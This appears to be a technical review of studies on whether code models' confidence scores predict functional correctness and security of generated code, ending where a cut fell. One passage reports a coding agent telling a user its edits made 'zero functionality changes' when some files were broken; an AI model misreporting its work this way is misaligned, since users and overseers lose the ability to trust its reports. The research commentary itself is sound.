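In *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?*, Melo, Reis and colleagues collected 2,516 pairs of vulnerable and patched code from public projects, covering 25 types of vulnerability. Six open base models with 3 to 13 billion parameters scored the changed lines and some of the surrounding code. The abstract reports a "bias toward insecure code in approximately 92% of cases", but the study's separate measures disagree with each other.

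| Measure | Pairs in which the patch does better, across the six models |
|---|---|
| Total log-probability | 15.0% to 16.3% |
| Perplexity | 72.5% to 75.9% |
| Average entropy | 72.4% to 76.4% |
| All three together | 7.5% to 9.2% |

In about three quarters of the pairs, the patched code had lower perplexity, meaning it was more predictable per token, and the models' predictions had lower entropy, meaning they were less uncertain. Melo and colleagues get the 92% figure by counting a pair as biased if at least one of the three measures favours the vulnerable version. If each measure independently favoured either version at random, 87.5% of pairs would still count as biased. In about 60% of pairs, perplexity and entropy both favoured the patch and only the total log-probability favoured the vulnerable version.

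Total log-probability tends to be lower for longer code, and the patched versions were on average 71 to 136 tokens longer, depending on the model's tokenizer. Suppose a vulnerable snippet has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.80, for a total of −80. A patch adds 75 tokens of error handling that lower the total by 25 nats, and the probabilities of the original 100 tokens don't change. The patched version is then less probable by total log-probability (−105), but more probable by the per-token average, which rises to −0.60, and by perplexity, which falls from 2.23 to 1.82.

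Average perplexity improves whenever a patch adds enough routine text, such as brackets and error messages, so the perplexity result doesn't prove a preference for secure code. The same problem could affect Ray and colleagues' comparison of bugs with fixes, since the fixes in their data added 204,242 lines and removed 88,058. The researchers found no sign of such a distortion, however.

The extra length of the patches could explain the size of the gaps in Melo and colleagues' data. They convert each difference in total log-probability into a loss, which nearly equals the gap in nats when the vulnerable code is much more probable. For CodeLlama-13B, the average loss ranged from 30 to 71 across the twelve most prominent types of vulnerability, and the patches had an average of 79 extra tokens. Length alone would produce losses of that size if each extra token lowered the total log-probability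 by 0.4 to 0.9 nats, which is a geometric mean probability of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 per token.

The example that Melo and colleagues use to introduce the problem is one where length plays no part. NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing, had code that handled nested arrays before checking whether the number of dimensions was within the limit. The patched version does the check first. These are the scores from DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B:

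| | Vulnerable | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −300.22 | −305.13 |
| Perplexity | 4.98 | 5.11 |
| Average log-probability | −1.605 | −1.631 |
| Average entropy | 1.36 | 1.30 |

Dividing each total by its average gives about 187 tokens for both versions. The totals differ by 4.9 nats, which makes the vulnerable text about 136 times as probable. Spread over 187 tokens, that difference is only 0.026 nats per token, or less than 3% in probability. The model did give the vulnerable order a higher probability here, but the combination in the table, with the total and perplexity favouring the vulnerable code and entropy favouring the patch, occurred in fewer than 5.8% of pairs.

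### Does the length control answer the objection?

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their total is sensitive to length but argue that length does not explain the result. For CodeLlama-7B, they correlated the number of extra tokens in each patch with whether the patch had the higher total. The correlation was −0.078, and they found no significant effect in a regression on the same two quantities ($p = 0.595$). The two figures are hard to reconcile, because with about 2,500 pairs a correlation of −0.078 would be highly significant ($t \approx -3.9$).

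Even a correlation near zero would not settle the matter. A patch that is 10 tokens longer may already have the lower total, and one that is 3,400 tokens longer can't lose any more decisively on a yes-or-no outcome. Take 100 invented pairs in which length decides everything:

| Number of pairs | Length of patch compared with vulnerable code | Version with the higher total |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 tokens shorter | Patch |
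| 82 | 10 tokens longer | Vulnerable |
| 2 | 3,400 tokens longer | Vulnerable |

The patches are on average 75 tokens longer than the code they fix and are the more probable version in 16% of pairs, much as in the real data. But the correlation between a patch's extra length and whether it is more probable is only −0.07, because two extreme values account for most of the spread in lengths. A better control would compare only pairs of nearly equal length.

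Melo and colleagues keep the total probability because they regard its penalty on longer, safer code as part of the problem, since a model does have to write those extra tokens. They also argue that greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, will produce the version with the higher total. That doesn't always follow, because greedy decoding compares single tokens rather than whole passages. Suppose a model is writing a file server and has just written the code that joins two paths. It gives a probability of 0.6 to `if`, which begins a safety check, and 0.4 to `return`, which skips it. After `return`, the rest is nearly certain, so the unsafe version has a total probability of about 0.4. After `if`, there are several good ways to write the check, and the most likely has a probability of 0.5, for a total of 0.3. The unsafe version is more probable than any single safe version,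 yet greedy decoding writes the safe one. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would also begin a check 60% of the time.

The total log-probability is also a poor guide to what the model will generate. A log-probability of −300.22 means a probability of about $10^{-130}$, so DeepSeek-Coder would practically never write the vulnerable NumPy passage by sampling, and the patched one is even less likely. To find out whether the model tends to write safe or unsafe code, a researcher would need to compare the combined probability of all safe continuations with that of all unsafe ones from the same starting point, or have the model write the code many times and test the results.

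### Why a model's own code may be different

These comparisons can also make bugs look easier to find than they are, because a reviewer has only one version of the code and no patch to compare it with. If every patch had a slightly lower perplexity than the code it replaced, the paired test would give a perfect result, but ordinary variation between files could still hide the difference from a reviewer. Ray and colleagues also ranked buggy lines among all the others, which is closer to a reviewer's task, and the raw scores were much less impressive than the average gap.

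These collections include a bug only after somebody has found and fixed it, so flaws that nobody noticed count as sound code. If odd-looking bugs are easier for people to find, the collections will contain too many of them and exaggerate the link between low probability and error. Public bugs and their fixes may also be in a model's training data, in which case its probabilities partly reflect what it has memorised.

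The models tested, which range from n-gram counters to GPT-4o, are a limited guide to current ones. Melo and colleagues tested only base models. The models also scored the code without the request that led to it, which a coding agent would see.

A model rarely writes the improbable mistakes that are easiest to spot in human code. In the extreme case of greedy decoding, it always writes its most probable token. Dinh and colleagues' score, calculated from the model's own probabilities, would then be zero for every token in the program, including those that make up its bugs.

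## Does confidence predict whether generated code passes its tests?

Researchers check a model's confidence in its own code by having it write a program, recording its confidence, and comparing that confidence with whether the program passes its tests. These tests check whether the code does its task, not whether it is secure.

### Only half of the most confident completions pass

In an early study, Spiess and colleagues compared confidence with test results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Codex and for CodeGen2, an open model with 16 billion parameters. The models wrote short Python functions, filled in single lines in 50 open-source projects and repaired one-line bugs. GPT-3.5 was asked, for example, to finish a method that clears jobs from a list and takes an optional tag. It wrote a line that kept every job whose tag differed from the one given. The line was wrong, although its average token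 probability was 91%. Among all line completions with an average above 90%, only 52% passed their tests.

GPT-3.5 passed on 33% of the lines overall, so a high average did make success more likely. The score was somewhat useful for ranking completions but was far too high as an estimate of correctness. For scores computed from token probabilities, calibration error ranged from 0.09 to 0.73.

| Task | Pass rate | Calibration error, average token probability | Calibration error, total probability |
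|---|---|---|---|
| Single lines in real projects | 33% | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Short functions (HumanEval) | 65% | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Short functions (MBPP) | 72% | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| One-line repairs (Defects4J) | 19% | 0.73 | 0.28 |

Judging by these errors, the average token probability was around 0.8 to 0.9 on every task, so it was close to the pass rate only on tasks where most programs passed. The total probability of a whole function is nearly zero, so its calibration error on MBPP almost equals the pass rate. A low error in this table is therefore partly a coincidence between a measure's typical value and the task's pass rate.

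Spiess and colleagues tried to correct the scores with Platt scaling, which fits a curve that turns raw confidence into an estimated pass rate. The curve's two parameters stretch and shift the log-odds of the confidence. They fitted the curve on four fifths of the data and applied it to the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been held out once. The average calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.03.

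Some of that improvement doesn't help distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. If a score is unrelated to correctness, the best rescaling curve gives every program the overall pass rate. The skill score measures improvement over that baseline. After rescaling, token probabilities had skill scores of 0.07 to 0.09 on single lines, between about zero and 0.15 on functions, and at or near zero on repairs.

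Rescaling also needs programs with known test results. The skill score turned positive only with more than 64 of them, and it kept improving with hundreds more. A curve fitted to one kind of task also doesn't always work on another. When Spiess and colleagues fitted one to total probabilities on single lines and applied it to whole functions, the average skill score dropped from 0.12 to −1.28, much worse than always quoting the pass rate. A total probability near zero, which is a bad sign for a short line, is normal for a long function.

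The best result on single lines came from showing GPT-3.5 five similar completions from the same experiment, with their test results, and then asking whether its own completion was correct. With rescaling, this reached a skill score of 0.15, compared with zero without the examples. Five randomly chosen examples didn't help. A team could collect such examples by logging which completions pass, but it would have to run the tests first.

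### The least certain token is a better guide than the average

Bouchard and colleagues tested more ways of turning token probabilities into one score. Five models, two from OpenAI and three from Google, attempted 1,055 contest problems in Python, 386 small problems in Java and 270 database queries in SQL. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC among the five models.

| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
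|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability (geometric) | 0.58–0.76 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.53–0.68 |
| Mean margin between the top two tokens | 0.55–0.76 | 0.53–0.64 | 0.52–0.67 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.71–0.78 | 0.60–0.71 | 0.60–0.68 |
| Entropy at the most uncertain position | 0.77–0.80 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |
| Agreement among samples (functional entropy) | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |
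| P(True) | 0.75–0.83 | 0.53–0.69 | 0.65–0.82 |
| Stated confidence | 0.60–0.80 | 0.55–0.62 | 0.54–0.74 |

Among the scores computed from the program's token probabilities, entropy at the most uncertain position did best in 12 of the 15 model-language combinations. This supports the token fragility argument that an average hides the few tokens a program depends on. The gap was widest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the five models in Python, where the mean probability scored 0.58 and the minimum scored 0.76. In SQL, the mean was close to guessing for two of the Gemini models. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that the rigid syntax of queries keeps token probabilities high whether or not the query is right.

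Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91% of the Python problems, so about 90 of every 1,000 programs would fail. Suppose a reviewer reads only flagged programs and accepts flagging 10% of the passing ones, or 91 programs. If the scores for passing and failing programs follow bell curves of equal width, functional entropy would also flag about 47 of the 90 failures, and mean token probability about 14. Flagging 10% of all programs at random would catch nine. Even with functional entropy, the reviewer would miss nearly half of the failing programs, and about two thirds of the flagged programs would pass.

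### Grouping samples by what they do

Functional entropy and its relatives look past the wording of programs to their behaviour. Suppose a model gets the request for an age check ten times and writes these conditions:

| Condition | Samples | Age 17 | Age 18 | Age 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `age >= 18` | 4 | refused | admitted | admitted |
| `age > 17` | 2 | refused | admitted | admitted |
| `age > 18` | 4 | refused | refused | admitted |

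The method runs all ten programs on the same inputs and puts programs with identical results into one group. Here that gives a group of six and a group of four. It then applies the entropy formula to the groups instead of to tokens:

$$H = -0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.67 \text{ nats}$$

If all ten programs behaved differently, the entropy would be $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. Dividing the actual entropy by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence of 0.71. The two ways of writing the correct rule no longer count as disagreement.

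The confidence depends on the inputs. If they were only 17 and 19, all ten programs would fall into one group and the confidence would be 1, although four of the programs are wrong. It would also be 1 if the model wrote `age > 18` all ten times, and no choice of inputs would then lower it.

Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, grouped programs by symbolic execution, which replaces concrete inputs with symbols and searches for any input on which two programs behave differently. They took five samples per problem from GPT-3.5 and from CodeGen-6B, an older open model, and compared the entropy across the groups with the share of test cases that the top-ranked program passed. For GPT-3.5, the correlation was −0.56 on easy contest problems and about −0.5 on medium and hard ones. The program's raw probability had a correlation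 of at most 0.17. For CodeGen, the entropy correlations were only −0.24 and −0.31. Sharma and David call their correlations "strong" in some places and "weak" in others. A correlation of −0.56 accounts for about 31% of the variation in test results.

Sharma and David also tried a measure based on mutual information. It adds an earlier answer to the prompt and measures how much the next answer changes, on the theory that the answer should not change if the model has learned the solution. Its correlations were weaker, at −0.22 for GPT-3.5 on the easy problems. They think this is because the problems were unambiguous, while the measure was designed to separate missing knowledge from questions that have several good answers.

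Sharma and David found that once the programs are grouped, giving each sample equal weight works about as well as weighting samples by their token probabilities. Their example shows how weighting can mislead. CodeGen was asked to count passengers over 60 from coded strings, and it wrote three programs that each read a different wrong part of the string. The programs' normalised probabilities were 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. The usual entropy formula would give 0.005 nats, which is near certainty, while equal weights give 1.10 nats, the maximum for three groups. Sharma and David got a high value of 7.4 because their formula adds up $-\log p$ for each group without multiplying by $p$.

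They then used the scores to decide when GPT-3.5 should withhold its answer. They chose a threshold on half of the data and tested it on the other half, where the two entropy scores led to the right decision 81.2% and 77.8% of the time. They report that wrong programs were let through in only 0.01% of cases. That can't be right, because one problem out of their 831 would be 0.12%. The other percentages in the results suggest that they meant 1%. The raw probability led to the right decision only 36.5% of the time, less than a rule that always makes whichever decision is more often right, so it is a poor baseline for measuring the improvement.

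Bouchard and colleagues used a language model to judge whether programs were equivalent, without running them. When they replaced it with a model trained to compare English sentences, nearly all programs ended up in one group, and AUROC was close to 0.5 in most cases. The language-model judge rarely merged programs that behaved differently, but it often separated equivalent ones, in 10% to 18% of responses for Python and up to 45% for SQL. Those mistakes make the code-writing model look less certain than it is, which adds review time but doesn't hide bugs. Five samples gave nearly the same AUROC as ten.

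### When every sample makes the same mistake

A model's wrong programs for a problem often share the same error. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, drew six programs per problem from each of two open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Among easy contest problems where at least three of the six programs failed, five or six programs were wrong in the same way on 31% of problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B.

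One task was to work backwards through a list and count the steps needed to collect every number from 1 to $k$. Qwen3-8B wrote three differently worded programs that all wrongly counted only the steps that landed on a number in that range, so its entropy was zero. GLM4-9B failed in a different way, so pooling the two models' programs revealed a disagreement. When Wei and colleagues drew three programs from each model instead of six from one, the share of failed problems with a group of five or more programs fell to 6%.

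Pooling clearly improved decisions about which code to trust. When set to accept 5% of Qwen3-8B's failing answers, a filter based on the model's own entropy accepted 40% of its correct answers, and pooling with GLM4-9B raised this to 72%. The benefit was smaller when the partner came from the same family. For the 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, pairing with the smaller version did not improve the correlation with correctness. Pooling also doesn't expose a bad habit that both models learned from the same public code, because they will still agree on it.

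Sorting programs into groups also discards how much they differ. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, measure the distance between two groups as the fraction of test inputs on which their outputs differ, with partial credit for some crashes. The score for the program a user would see is

$$D = \sum_i p_i d_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of samples in each other group and $d_i$ is that group's distance from the program. If six of ten samples agree with the program, three differ from it on one input in ten and one differs on every input, then $D = 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.13$. If the four dissenters differed on every input, $D$ would be 0.4. A plain count of dissenters gives 40% in both cases.

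On contest problems, this score had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.84 for four models. Computing it requires neither token probabilities nor a second model as judge, and with three samples run on three inputs, the AUROC for GPT-4o-mini was still 0.78. But the method normally creates its inputs by altering the benchmark's test cases, and a developer with a new task may not have test cases to alter. When He and colleagues generated inputs from the function's signature and description alone, the AUROC for GPT-4o-mini dropped from 0.84 to 0.79.

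### Rewriting code when the model is unsure

If low confidence marks bad code, a model could try again whenever its confidence is low. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* tested this on three models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. Mean token entropy correlated with correctness at only −0.22 to −0.42. A small classifier triggered new attempts. It used the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the model computes its next token, to predict whether repeated samples would disagree. If the predicted disagreement was too high, the model wrote the program again with some randomness, up to five times.

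Having the models retry low-confidence code lowered the pass rate in five of six settings. The losses were small. Three of the settings had only 31 problems each, so a reported drop of 3.23 percentage points meant one more failed problem. Across the five settings, the models lost a net 16 problems. In the sixth, where the initial pass rate was 18%, the model gained nine. A plausible reason for the losses is that the first attempts used the model's most likely tokens and the retries did not. If confidence only weakly predicts correctness, many good first attempts will be replaced by worse retries.

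The experiment also had models retry until their code passed the tests, which raised pass rates by 6 to 26 points. The same tests decided the final score, so retrying was almost certain to raise it. The paper's strongest predictor, labeled P(True), has a similar problem. It is actually the share of repeated samples that pass the real tests, so it already uses the test results it is supposed to predict.

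### Finding the wrong line

In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, a master's thesis, Klassert (2026) trained classifiers on the hidden states of four open models to predict whether a program would pass its tests. On contest problems, classifiers using a single hidden state from near the end of the response reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, which is better than most scores based on token probabilities. But they need access to the model's internals and training on thousands of programs with known test results. Their predictions also cover the whole program, so a reviewer still has to find the bug.

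The thesis also tested whether uncertain tokens hold the most information about errors. For one model, Qwen3-Coder, a classifier given only the hidden states at high-entropy positions had an AUROC of 0.88, while one given only those at low-entropy positions reached 0.90. This result counts against the idea that a program's errors show at its uncertain tokens. It doesn't make entropy useless, because hidden states can carry information that token probabilities don't.

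To get labels for individual lines, Klassert had a model repair each failing program with as few edits as possible and treated the changed lines as faulty. These labels matched the actual bug in nearly 90% of 100 cases checked by hand. Picking out faulty lines from a mixture of good and bad programs was much harder than judging whole programs. When the program was already known to be wrong, the three most suspicious lines included a faulty one 81% of the time in the best setting.

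That figure is less impressive than it sounds if many lines are faulty. In Qwen3-Coder's failing programs, the repairs changed about 42% of the lines. If those changes were spread evenly, three lines picked at random would include a changed line about 80% of the time. For gpt-oss-20B, with 17% of lines changed, they would include one about 43% of the time. Real changes cluster in some programs, which lowers both numbers, but a hit rate still needs to be compared with random picking to show that the method locates bugs.

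Highlighting a model's uncertain tokens might still help programmers. Spiess and colleagues summarise an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which highlighting the tokens people were likely to edit in generated functions helped programmers more than highlighting tokens with low raw probability. This fits the earlier observation that many improbable tokens are harmless choices, such as variable names. Johnson and colleagues instead compared several completions of the same file to highlight the places a programmer would probably change.

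### Newer models and coding agents

Most of these results come from models that are now old or small. The strongest model in He and colleagues' experiments was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 83% of the contest problems on its first try. Their distance score had an AUROC of 0.83 for Opus 4.5, almost the same as for GPT-3.5, which solved 31%. At least on short, self-contained problems, disagreement among samples still predicted failures as models improved. It is unclear whether this holds for the models that have since replaced Opus 4.5.

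Agents that edit many files are harder to study, because confidence in a single edit is not the same as confidence in the finished task. Bouchard and colleagues leave such agents to future work and expect errors to carry over from one step to the next. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It had models tidy up contest programs without changing what they do, then tried to predict which programs the models would break, using the original file's perplexity, its length and a commercial score for how easily people can understand it. For five open models, AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.57, with most of the predictive power coming from the readability score. But this perplexity measures how predictable the original code is to the model, which may have little to do with the model's confidence in its changes.

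Borg and colleagues also gave 1,000 files to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which broke 4.5% of them. The same underlying model broke about 15% when they prompted it directly. The agent was mostly more cautious, often only renaming and reformatting. It also told the user there were "zero functionality changes", which wasn't always true. If breakages were independent, an agent that breaks 4.5% of files would have a 60% chance of breaking at least one in a batch of 20, so that assurance about the whole batch would be wrong more often than right.

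An agent that can run tests can fix the failures they reveal before it submits its code, leaving mainly the bugs that the tests miss. None of the AUROCs above measure how well confidence would predict those bugs.

### Why the results range from strong to poor

How well confidence predicts passing depends heavily on the kind of task. For GPT-4o-mini, the distance score had an AUROC of 0.84 on contest problems but 0.67 on BigCodeBench, a collection of more practical tasks that rely on software libraries. Such tasks often have several acceptable outputs, so two correct programs can produce different ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because Klassert's classifiers don't compare outputs and also did much worse there, with a best result of about 0.75 on the version with short instructions.

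On a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems, a confidence score may predict test results well just because it tracks difficulty. Sharma and David's results suggest that difficulty isn't the main cause, since their correlations hardly changed when they looked at easy, medium and hard problems separately, though problems still vary in difficulty within each level. A measure of difficulty can help a reviewer decide which tasks to check, but it won't help much in choosing between two attempts at the same task.

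Studies give mixed results on whether confidence predicts correctness better in stronger models. In Bouchard and colleagues' Python results, the AUROC of the mean token probability fell from 0.76 to 0.69 to 0.58 across three Gemini models as their pass rates rose from 67% to 87% to 91%. Wei and colleagues found that confidence was more informative in the largest open models they tested. Entropy computed from token probabilities had a correlation with correctness of about −0.42 for the two largest models. For the five smaller ones, the correlation ranged from −0.11 to 0.27, so for some of them more uncertainty went with better code. The two studies used different scores and different measures of success, so they may not contradict each other, but neither supports a general rule that confidence becomes more or less reliable as models improve.

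Code length barely predicts failure, but it distorts some confidence scores. Spiess and colleagues used length as a baseline, and after rescaling it had almost no predictive skill on any task. Sharma and David found that the total probability of a whole program could become too small for the computer to represent.

Even similar scores can give very different results. He and colleagues tested an entropy score much like functional entropy, with groups chosen by a language model, and report an AUROC of 0.61 for GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. Bouchard and colleagues report 0.86 for the same model on the same collection. They sampled at a temperature of 1.0, while He and colleagues used 0.6, which may explain part of the gap. But raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the AUROC of He and colleagues' own score only from 0.78 to 0.85. The choice of language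 model for the grouping probably matters too. He and colleagues' comparisons with rival methods deserve some caution, because another of their baselines has figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini that are identical to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

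## Does confidence separate secure from insecure generated code?

A confidence score that predicts failed functional tests may not help with security, because an insecure program can still pass those tests. To find out whether a model is less confident when it writes such code, researchers need a second set of tests that attack the program, or at least a tool that detects the weakness.

### Copilot's most confident suggestion

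*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) made an early comparison using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on Codex. At the time, Copilot could display a score beside each suggestion that combined the probabilities of all its tokens. The researchers wrote 54 unfinished C and Python programs, each inviting one of 18 common types of weakness, and requested 25 completions for each program. They checked the completions with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known weaknesses, or by hand.

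Of the 1,084 valid programs, 477 were vulnerable. The top-scoring suggestion was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 scenarios. Based on the paper's counts for each scenario, picking one suggestion at random in each would have produced about 25 vulnerable programs, so choosing by score did almost nothing to avoid them. The highest score for a vulnerable top suggestion, 0.96, was for a C program that requested memory and used it without checking that the request had succeeded. All 24 valid suggestions in that scenario had the same flaw.

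In one part of the experiment, Copilot's confidence score apparently tracked how well a suggestion matched the surrounding code, whether that code was safe or not. Pearce and colleagues took a database task in which 6 of 25 suggestions were open to SQL injection, where a visitor's input can change the command sent to the database. When they added a different, secure database function to the file, none of 18 suggestions was vulnerable. When they added a vulnerable function instead, 17 of 18 were. Copilot's confidence rose both times. This was a single scenario, and in 2025 *SoK* found that vulnerable context had much less influence.

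Pearce and colleagues didn't check whether the generated programs worked, so some of those they counted as secure may have been broken. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) tried to repeat the study, but by then Copilot no longer displayed its confidence scores.

### 899 tasks with two sets of tests

Rahman and colleagues ran every program against both functional and security tests. Of their 899 tasks, 819 are Python tasks from the benchmark SecCodePLT and 64 are Python, C and C++ tasks from another benchmark, CWEval. They wrote the other 16 to cover neglected types of weakness. The security tests they wrote check how a program behaves instead of whether it uses a particular function. For password storage, one test hashes the same password twice and checks that the results differ, as they will with any correctly salted method. No prompt mentions a type of weakness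 or asks for a particular protection.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and eleven open models with 1.5 to 33 billion parameters each attempted every task six times, three times at a temperature of 0.2 and three at 0.8. The researchers could measure 64,137 of the resulting programs. Of these, 38,774 passed their functional tests, and 14,495 of the working programs, or 37%, failed a security test.

| Generator | Tasks | Working programs that were insecure |
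|---|---|---|
| Eleven open models | 899 | 24% to 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 899 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80 | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 | 8% |
| Two agents built on small open models | 80 | 31% and 34% |

The 80 tasks combine those from CWEval with the 16 new ones, so the rates for the two frontier models are not directly comparable with those in the first two rows. Rahman and colleagues call the frontier and agent results "directional" because the samples are small. The agents used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and could take up to ten steps with tools. Their high rates may be due more to the size of the models than to the use of agents.

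### The writer's confidence is close to useless

Rahman and colleagues measured confidence by generation uncertainty, the average negative log-probability per token. They tested this measure by using it to rank working programs, choose among a model's attempts at one task, and look for the vulnerable statement within a program.

| Test of the writer's confidence | Result | Random order or choice |
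|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all tasks | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| AUROC, CWEval only | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| AUROC, agents' edits | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Secure program chosen from six samples | 64.7% | 54.0% |
| The same choice, in the breakdown by model | 60% | 53% |
| The same choice, on a sample of 148 tasks | 52.5% | 52.9% |
| Vulnerable statement ranked first | 5% | 9% |
| Vulnerable statement in the top three | 26% | 26% |

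An AUROC of 0.61 helps a reviewer only a little. Among 1,000 working programs, of which 374 are insecure, a reviewer might flag those with the lowest confidence scores and accept flagging 10% of the secure ones. If the scores for secure and insecure programs follow bell curves of equal width, the reviewer would flag 63 secure programs and about 70 insecure ones. Reading 133 programs at random would turn up about 50 insecure ones. Either way, about 300 insecure programs would go unread.

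On CWEval, programs with higher confidence scores were, if anything, slightly more likely to be insecure. This reversal was stronger for the agents' edits, where an AUROC of 0.40 means that the insecure edit had the higher score in 60% of comparisons between a secure and an insecure edit. If this result held up, a monitor could flag high-confidence edits, but two small agents on 80 tasks are not enough evidence to justify that rule. The table has no AUROCs for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

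Choosing among samples is a fairer test, because all the candidates answer the same request. Rahman and colleagues looked only at sets of samples with at least one secure and one insecure working program. Picking the most confident program beat a random pick by 11 points, by 7 points or not at all, depending on which part of the results one reads. The benefit also varied among models, from 17 points for Granite-3.3-8B down to 0 to 2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and two versions of DeepSeek-Coder.

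Choosing among candidate programs by confidence helps partly for reasons unrelated to security. In a separate test that didn't screen the candidates with functional tests first, Rahman and colleagues found that the advantage of picking by confidence came from avoiding programs that don't work. Among the picks that did work, 79% of those chosen by confidence were secure, compared with 74% of those chosen at random. A team that runs its unit tests first already gets most of the advantage of picking by confidence.

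The most uncertain statement in a program was the vulnerable one less often than expected by chance. Vulnerable statements still tended to be slightly more uncertain than the others (AUROC 0.58). Both results can hold because a vulnerable statement can be more uncertain than most of its neighbours but less uncertain than a single line where the model had many harmless options.

The labels for vulnerable statements are biased, however. Rahman and colleagues marked a statement as vulnerable if the program failed its security test and a static analyser, which searches code without running it, reported the relevant kind of weakness at that statement. Analysers detect dangerous calls well but often overlook missing checks, so the 5% figure mostly describes dangerous calls. Confidence might be more or less useful for detecting missing checks.

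The study also tested only an average. For functional bugs, Bouchard and colleagues got clearly better results from the least certain position in a program than from the average. The same could be true for vulnerabilities, although the poor results for single statements are not encouraging.

### The same flaw in every sample

For 86% of the 14,495 insecure programs, every other program that the same model wrote for the same task at the same temperature was also insecure. This result is weaker than it may sound, because each program had at most two others to compare with. If a model has a 5% chance of writing a secure version, two other programs will both be insecure 90% of the time, but nine will all be insecure only 63% of the time. Larger samples would therefore expose some flaws that three samples miss. Still, if working programs were insecure independently of one another at the overall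 rate of 37%, two others would both be insecure only 14% of the time, so models evidently repeat most of these flaws when given the same task again.

Methods that measure agreement among samples can't detect a flaw that every sample shares. They can also miss a flaw when the samples differ, because they compare what programs do on ordinary inputs. A file server with a path check returns the same files for ordinary requests as one without it. A method like functional entropy would group them together and report complete agreement unless one of its test inputs was an attack.

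For password storage, relying on agreement between programs' outputs can favor insecure code. Suppose a model writes ten programs, five with a random salt and five without. A method that compares outputs would group the five unsalted programs together, because they all return the same hash for the same password. It would put each salted program in its own group, because each returns a different value. Since the method treats the largest group as the most trustworthy answer, it would rate the insecure code highest.

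If the flaw is a model's first choice and the secure version a less likely alternative, sampling at a higher temperature should produce more secure code. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for the Security of Code* (2025) reports this effect, with an average improvement of 38.2 percentage points at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0. The gain depended on the type of weakness:

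| Type of weakness | Average improvement at higher temperature |
|---|---|
| Injection | 42.1 points |
| Path traversal | 28.3 points |
| Passwords or keys written into the code | 19.8 points |

The paper's explanation is that secure patterns are rare in training data. Secure API uses that appear in less than 5% of that data made up 12.4% of the generated code at temperature 0 and 28.7% at temperature 1.0. This is indirect evidence that the insecure version was usually more probable, especially for injection.

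*Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that temperature affected how often GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B wrote vulnerable code, but that poorly specified prompts led to more vulnerabilities at every temperature tested.

### Why the task matters more than the model

The task explains 57% of the variance in whether a working program is insecure, while the model that wrote it explains 6%. A forecaster who knew only how often each task leads to insecure code would have a skill score of 0.57, and one who knew only each model's overall rate would score 0.06. Even the type of weakness a task is prone to predicts insecurity better than the model's confidence does. Rahman and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.77 for weakness type, with no inspection of the code.

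A likely reason is that the obvious solution is safe for some tasks and unsafe for others. In *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 20 models completed 18 programs for each of 18 types of weakness. In tasks that invited command injection, where user input ends up in an operating-system command, between 6% and 33% of each model's programs were secure. For SQL injection, the range was 89% to 100%, even though the two flaws are closely related. A language model assigned these labels and agreed with human experts on about three quarters of programs, but errors of that size could hardly create so wide a gap.

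*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) found a similar overlap among three models. The models produced nearly equal numbers of vulnerabilities, and nine of the 17 vulnerability types appeared in code from all three.

According to *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026), each model's code has a characteristic mix of weaknesses that carries over across kinds of application. The 6% figure also comes from a set of models that excludes the two frontier ones. Adding models with much lower rates would probably raise the share of the variance that the choice of model explains.

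Part of the task's influence may come from tests that enforce a requirement the prompt never states. For one type of weakness, in which a program lets users consume unlimited resources, 98% of the tasks test for a limit that the model was never told about. Every model is likely to fail such a test every time, which increases both the 57% and the share of insecure programs with only insecure siblings. The comparisons within a set of mixed samples avoid most of this problem because they leave out tasks on which all of a model's programs fail.

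The benchmark's makeup also limits how far the results apply. SecCodePLT supplies 91% of the programs, all of them in Python, where memory-safety bugs are rare. CWEval includes C and C++ and produced the less favourable AUROC of 0.47, but it has only 64 tasks.

A single confidence threshold works badly because whether code is secure depends mostly on the task. Suppose a model writes database queries and password functions with the same average token probability of 0.95, but nearly all the queries are safe and nearly all the password functions are unsafe. Any threshold that accepts the queries will also accept the password functions. A team would do better to list the risky kinds of task and review that code however confident the model was.

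### One changed character

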